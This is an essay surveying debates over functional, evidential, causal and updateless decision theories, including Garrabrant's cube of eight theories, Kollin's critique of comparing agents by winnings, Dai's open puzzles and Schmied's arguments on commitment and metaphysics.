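Carlsmith wanted a case in which FDT and an updateless version of EDT give different advice. In the discussion that followed, Garrabrant sorted decision theories by three choices, which form "a 2x2x2 cube". You can think of yourself as a physical object or as an algorithm that may run in several places. You can value your options by causal counterfactuals, as in CDT, or by conditional probabilities, as in EDT. You can update on everything you have observed, or be updateless.

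The table applies the eight combinations to an exact twin in the prisoner's dilemma, the letter about termites (XOR blackmail) and counterfactual mugging.

| You are | Options valued by | Updates? | Twin | Letter | Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a body | causes | yes (CDT) | defect | refuse | refuse |
| a body | causes | no | defect | refuse | pay |
| a body | evidence | yes (EDT) | cooperate | pay | refuse |
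| a body | evidence | no | cooperate | refuse | pay |
| an algorithm | causes | yes (TDT) | cooperate | refuse | refuse |
| an algorithm | causes | no (FDT) | cooperate | refuse | pay |
| an algorithm | evidence | yes | cooperate | pay | refuse |
| an algorithm | evidence | no | cooperate | refuse | pay |

The only people who defect against an exact twin are those who think of themselves as bodies and consider only what their choices cause. If everyone thought of themselves as algorithms, causal and evidential theorists would agree about twins, but they would still disagree about the letter if they updated on receiving it. Carlsmith's question was hard to answer because FDT and updateless EDT for algorithms give the same advice in all three cases. Demski answered it with the Troll Bridge problem.

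Garrabrant said that "the heart of FDT is about the algorithm question", and that most decision theorists had not really considered it. Bensinger agreed. He thought the FDT paper was meant to be neutral between conditional probabilities and counterfactuals, but used counterfactuals because they were easier to explain to philosophers.

Demski preferred to divide the first choice into three. You can think of yourself as one instance of your algorithm, as all its instances, or as your policy. He pointed out that you cannot change your whole algorithm, but you control which output it gives for each input. Someone who chooses for all her instances may take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem and still be confused when the boxes are transparent. If she thinks only about acts, she asks what she and her copies should do now that they see the million, and overlooks that the predictor's decision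 to fill the box depended on what she would do if she saw it full. Thinking about policies does not make her updateless. In counterfactual mugging, she could compare policies using all her current information, including that the coin landed heads, and refuse to pay.

### An ideal rule for agents who are not ideal

Garrabrant held several views about the choice between EDT and CDT, some of them only tentatively. In what he called his "standard view", EDT is philosophically correct in the way that Bayesian probability is, while CDT is an uglier theory that gives the same answers in ideal conditions. He thought the theories give different answers only when the agent has strange beliefs, because an ideal Bayesian who is also updateless can use the tickle defence. "Unfortunately," he added, "all agents have weird non-Bayesian epistemics." An embedded agent never reasons in ideal conditions, and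 he thought CDT was better suited to getting the right answer despite strange beliefs. In Troll Bridge, for example, an agent with separate causal beliefs can cross, while an EDT agent's own proof stops it from crossing.

Garrabrant also partly believed that updateless EDT for algorithms is right for an ideal reasoner, and that all three choices give the rest of us tools for getting roughly the right answer. He said that pretending to be an ideal reasoner "leads to catastrophe". But he suggested that the question of EDT versus CDT may stop making sense once you identify with your algorithm correctly, and hoped that successors to Cartesian frames would remove the question. These views conflict, because EDT cannot be right for ideal agents if the question has no meaning.

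Demski rejected the idea of an ideal that is dangerous to follow. He thought the true standard of rationality should be sound for embedded agents to follow, and that the paradox should disappear as concepts improve. His example of a better ideal was the logical inductor, which has provable guarantees and could run on a large but finite computer. He also doubted that updatelessness was well defined for embedded agents, because it requires a prior, and a realistic agent may have only "a sequence of semi-coherent belief states".

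### What experience would teach

Demski thought that EDT and CDT agents would eventually learn to behave the same way, even in Newcomb's problem. What they learn depends on whether the predictor knows the agent's act better than the agent does.

Suppose an agent plays many rounds of Newcomb's problem and acts as it intends, except that its hand slips once in a hundred rounds. One predictor reads the agent's intention with 90% accuracy but cannot foresee the slips. When the agent intends to take both boxes, the opaque box is full 10% of the time, whether or not the agent's hand slips. The agent knows its own intention, so its act gives it no further evidence about what the box contains, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

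If the predictor also foresees the slips, the box is full whenever the agent takes one box, even when it meant to take both. The act is then evidence about the contents even if the agent already knows its intention, so EDT recommends taking one box.

Demski expects a CDT agent to learn the same lessons if it discovers causes by experiment. The slips work as experiments. With the better predictor, the contents match the act every time, so the agent could not learn by experiment that its act does not cause the contents. Demski goes further than Huttegger, who thought the theories still conflict when the predictor knows more than the chooser.

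Demski admitted that his assumption about how CDT learns may be contentious. A causal theorist who saw somebody fill the box an hour ago will trust what she saw over any pattern in the results. Yet under Lewis's formula, she should take only one box if she thinks there is more than a one in a thousand chance that the contents depend on her choice, and a long enough series of rounds might persuade her that there is. The argument doesn't help someone who faces the problem only once.

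Beckstead asked how to apply these ideas to an ordinary case like a presidential election. If you control the choices of people who are similar enough to you, how many votes does your favoured candidate gain when you vote? Demski said he would ask how strongly other people's decisions correlate with yours.

A reader suggested a small model with ten voters and two candidates. Every voter has the same chance of choosing the first candidate, either 60% or 40%, and both possibilities are equally likely. If you vote for the first candidate, the 60% possibility becomes more probable, and each of the other nine voters has a 52% chance of choosing the first candidate too. If you vote for the second, that chance is 48%. Your choice therefore shifts the expected number of other votes for the first candidate by 9 × 0.04 = 0.36, so your vote counts as 1.36 votes under EDT and one under CDT.

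But if you already know which way you lean, you learn nothing new from your vote, and EDT also counts it as a single vote. Demski therefore asks how strong the correlation would be if he forgot some of what he knows. He calls this ad hoc and gives no rule for how much to forget. He also thinks such reasoning would rarely change how he votes, because few voters think this way and so few votes are correlated with his.

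### Comparing what agents win

In 2022, Sylvester Kollin used Garrabrant's cube to criticize the case for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares compare FDT with CDT and EDT by how much agents following each theory earn. Kollin argues that this comparison is not meaningful because the theories assume different accounts of what the agent is, and so address different decision problems. He would first settle on an account of the agent and then compare theories that share it. If the agent is an algorithm, timeless decision theory is CDT, and FDT is the updateless version of CDT.

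FDT and CDT disagree about the twins case only because FDT treats both twins as one agent and CDT treats them as two. Updatelessness plays no part in the disagreement. Kollin compares this to two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which beings are conscious. They will often recommend different acts, but that difference is not evidence about whether only pleasure matters.

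Kollin invents "genetic decision theory" to show how little a win in the twin case proves. According to this theory, you are your genes, so an identical twin is also you and makes the same choice you do. Cooperating then brings $1,000,000 and defecting brings $1,000. Genetic decision theory "outperforms" CDT just as FDT does, but only because it assumes that the twins act together.

He applies the same test to the smoking lesion, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT gets the right answer and EDT the wrong one. An EDT agent that thinks of itself as an algorithm can reason that, if it smoked, it would be because its decision theory recommended it. The statistics linking smoking to the lesion come from people who smoked for other reasons, so they don't apply to this agent, and it smokes. FDT's advantage disappears once both theories use the same account of the agent.

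Readers objected that genetic decision theory is false, because someone who grew up with a twin who sometimes chooses differently is wrong to treat the two of them as one agent. One reader imagined identical twins with different decision theories, where the twin who follows genetic decision theory cooperates and the other defects. Another thought CDT makes the opposite mistake in Newcomb's problem by denying that the agent has copies.

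Kollin agreed that the genetic account is bad, and said this was his point. He argued that we should reject it because it makes false predictions, and judge the algorithmic account the same way, without appealing to winnings. He denied that CDT involves a false belief, since a causal theorist may know that the predictor's head contains a perfect copy of her, and ignore the copy because nothing she does can affect it.

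He also thought there was no objective measure of performance, since each theory has its own definition of expected value. This goes a little too far, because we can measure how much money people win. If identical twins choose independently and each cooperates half the time, cooperators average $500,000 and defectors $501,000, not the $1,000,000 and $1,000 that genetic decision theory predicts. Winnings can therefore show that an account gets the facts wrong, but they can't settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers, who predict the same winnings.

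One reader proposed a tournament in a simulated world full of predictors and other hazards. The winner would depend on how often each problem came up. Kollin noted that FDT agents would do well if there were many counterfactual muggings, and badly if they often faced Schwarz's problem about having children.

Results also depend on who else is playing. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, describes a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Suppose 90% cooperate and 10% follow CDT, and they meet at random in Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma. The cooperators average $900,000 and the CDT agents $901,000. If the cooperators all switched to defecting, everyone would get $1,000. The cooperators are therefore right to cooperate by their own standards, even though the CDT agents always do better.

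### More puzzles than before

Dai thought that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He would have told philosophers that updateless theory made their subject more puzzling than anyone had realized. Decision theory now had many major problems instead of just EDT versus CDT, and he was no longer sure that his own theory was on the right track. His list of seven included puzzles about the few CDT agents and about games between updateless agents in general.

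Several of the others concern what an agent is. UDT assigns a value to each possible history of the world, so its agent can't care especially about being one copy rather than another. People seem to care about this. Before you are copied, you may not mind which copy gets a prize, but afterwards you will want it yourself. UDT also replaces the question of how likely you are to be each of several similar observers with a question about your preferences, and Dai asked where those preferences come from.

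Another puzzle is how people should reason about their connections with other agents. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which lets it treat these connections as a mathematical problem. People can't read theirs, and Dai did not know how they should reason instead. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek argues that FDT's problem with impossible suppositions arises only under a strong assumption that rarely holds for human agents. If he is right, people's ignorance may spare them the problem of logical counterfactuals, but they still need to work out who shares their algorithm.

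Another problem is the order in which agents reason. An agent can gain by committing itself before a rival does, and Dai noted that such races extend into "logical time", which depends on who reasons first. It is also unclear how an updateless agent, which ignores what it has seen, could ignore what it has learned by calculation.

The last problem on the list is how to define logical conditionals and logical counterfactuals, and whether either leads to reasonable decisions. This is the choice between EDT and CDT, now applied to an algorithm's output.

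### Commitment or metaphysics

The argument revived in the summer of 2026, after the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published a long attack on FDT. Stuart Armstrong replied in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) that FDT may be poorly defined but that well-defined variants can do what it was meant to do. Elias Schmied, who sympathizes with FDT, thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing.

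Schmied first proposed that we stop calling LessWrong-style decision theory a decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* starts with Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 there. Once you arrive, nobody can make you pay. Under both CDT and EDT, you should then keep the money, although beforehand you would gladly have bound yourself to pay. Schmied suggests that you make one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. You will then pay the driver, out of loyalty to your past self. He adds that you may still call this irrational.

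Schmied's proposal fits the view, which Schwarz calls standard lore in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that being irrational can sometimes be better. But the proposal covers only updatelessness. Schmied says you still need EDT or CDT to work out which commitments would have been good, for instance when you face someone similar but not identical to you.

In a comment on the post, Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He hoped for an account on which you should always do what is rational. Until such an account was ruled out, he did not want to accept that we should make our future selves irrational. Schmied answered that rationality may have two sides, one about choosing and the other about commitment. He believed his own proposal ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics.

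He argued for this twelve days later, in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (July 2026). His example is a predictor who, like the blackmailer in the FDT paper, threatens only people he expects to pay. Before any threat arrives, you benefit from becoming someone who refuses. But suppose the predictor has already threatened you, and you have never thought about such cases, or you are an AI created a moment ago. Why should you refuse now?

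Schmied finds three possible answers:

- Other branches of reality exist, and your refusal makes it so that you are not blackmailed there.
- There is only one reality, but your refusal makes the version in which he threatened you impossible, so that something else happened.
- You may be the abstract computation that determines whether the threat occurs, and not the person receiving it.

All three are claims about what exists. Schmied thinks something like them is true, but he also thinks most people would not accept them without argument. He complains that the FDT paper claims to need no metaphysics, so its defenders and critics argue about winnings and the meaning of "rational" instead.

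Some readers denied that refusing requires any of this. One said that a person with ordinary beliefs about reality could judge an act by whether it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked in what sense refusing is successful for an agent already facing the threat, since refusing will leave the agent worse off. Another reader compared refusing to poker, where a good player sometimes folds because her strategy requires it, even if raising would win more on average. The comparison fails in equilibrium, because a player who randomizes between folding and raising expects to win the same amount from each, whereas the blackmail victim expects to lose by refusing.

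A third reader pointed out that causal theorists also consider things that cannot happen, since only one act is possible in a deterministic world. Schmied replied that causal theorists never suppose their act makes their own present situation impossible. This separates CDT from FDT, but the difference is over updatelessness. Both CDT and EDT recommend paying once the threat has arrived, so Schmied's question about what exists is not the old question about causes and evidence.

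Dai agreed that he had been open about the metaphysics of his 2009 proposal. He had suggested that all mathematical structures might exist, or that an agent might care about them even if they don't. If every possible world exists, he said, it makes sense not to discard the ones you don't observe. But this reasoning doesn't justify ignoring what you have learned by calculation, because it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too.

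Schmied's summary of his posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, ends with the claim that the necessary metaphysics is true. He argues that you can never rule out being a "freak observer", a chance process somewhere that briefly has your present experiences. Some of the worlds where this could happen contain another version of you whom the predictor would leave alone if you are someone who refuses, so refusing helps that person. By Schmied's account, this works only if you care about other versions of yourself and give enough weight to the worlds where nobody threatened them. If you give those worlds too little weight, you should pay.

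### Whether the agent could be in a simulation

Another reply from July 2026, *FDT only applies to embedded agents*, traces the trouble to how people state the problems. In the bomb case, critics ask what an agent should do if she knows she is not in a simulation. According to the post, only someone outside the universe could know that. An embedded agent who sees the bomb and knows the predictor almost never errs should conclude she is probably part of his simulation. She can then take the left-hand box, since no real person will burn.

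This would make the bomb a problem about where the agent is, as in Neal's argument about the simulated chooser, but only if the predictor makes his predictions by creating someone with the agent's experiences. The examiners Neal describes rely on statistics, so their predictions don't create anyone who sees a bomb.

A reader also rejected the claim in the post's title. A simple statistical model can predict people's choices in rock-paper-scissors after watching them for a while. An agent outside the universe, who communicates with it only through a narrow channel, could be predictable in the same way, and would also need to consider how its choices correlate with things inside the universe. The post's author replied that such a model predicts only a person's habits, and that the person could defeat it by using a random device. But the predictor keeps its edge as long as the person doesn't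 use one. Newcomb's problem can therefore arise for Alexei, the player outside the game, if the game has learned his habits.

### What could decide between accounts of the agent

Kollin tests an account of what an agent is by whether its predictions are true, and this test rules out the genetic account. If 40 out of 100 pairs of identical twins choose differently, identical twins are not one agent. But the test cannot distinguish the account on which an agent is a body from the one on which it is an algorithm. Someone who knows that an exact copy of her is in the next room will be equally sure that the copy will do as she does whether she thinks of herself as a body or as an algorithm, so both accounts predict the same rate of matching choices.

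Many people feel that they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, but this does not favour the algorithmic account either, because someone who thinks of herself as a body and follows EDT also cooperates (see the table of eight theories).

Dai has given a different reason for preferring algorithms: he saw no other way to make decision theory well defined. If an agent knows that its source code is S, the consequences of doing X could be defined as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". He doubts that anyone could give an equally exact definition for a physical object, because even a superintelligence could not know every detail of its own body. An evidential theorist can answer that she needs only a rough description of her decision and what she expects given that description. Dai's definition is also unfinished, since nobody knows how to work out what would follow if S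 gave an output that it does not actually give.

A working definition would be a good reason to adopt the algorithmic account, and so would a proof that the alternatives cannot have one. The definition would still have to answer an objection from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which MacAskill doubts that any fact settles which algorithm a machine runs. If which algorithm it runs is partly a matter of interpretation, so is how many copies an agent has.

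### What would survive agreement

The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory would continue unchanged if everyone agreed that agents are bodies, since most philosophers on both sides already think of agents this way. Agreement that agents are algorithms would end the dispute over exact copies, but the history of FDT shows that other parts would continue. Dai shares the algorithmic view with Yudkowsky and Soares, but wants to condition on an algorithm's output, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares intervene on it. In a comment quoted by Bensinger, Soares says this difference was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

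People who agreed to act as updateless algorithms could also disagree about which prior to use. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that updateless agents with different priors may adopt very different policies and fail to coordinate. This problem is new and has little to do with causes and evidence.

The old disagreement returns most clearly with people who are similar but not identical. Kollin doubts that FDT recommends cooperating with a twin who is not an exact copy, because a slightly different algorithm need not give the same output, and he thinks you need EDT to recommend it. Kollin suggests that Demski may just be expressing a commitment to EDT when he speaks of controlling agents who "sufficiently resemble" you, and Demski did answer the question about voting by appealing to correlation. Suppose the ten voters all think of themselves as algorithms, no two run the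 same one, and you do not yet know which way you lean. You would still count your vote as 1.36 votes if you value options by evidence, and as one if you value them by what your algorithm's output brings about.
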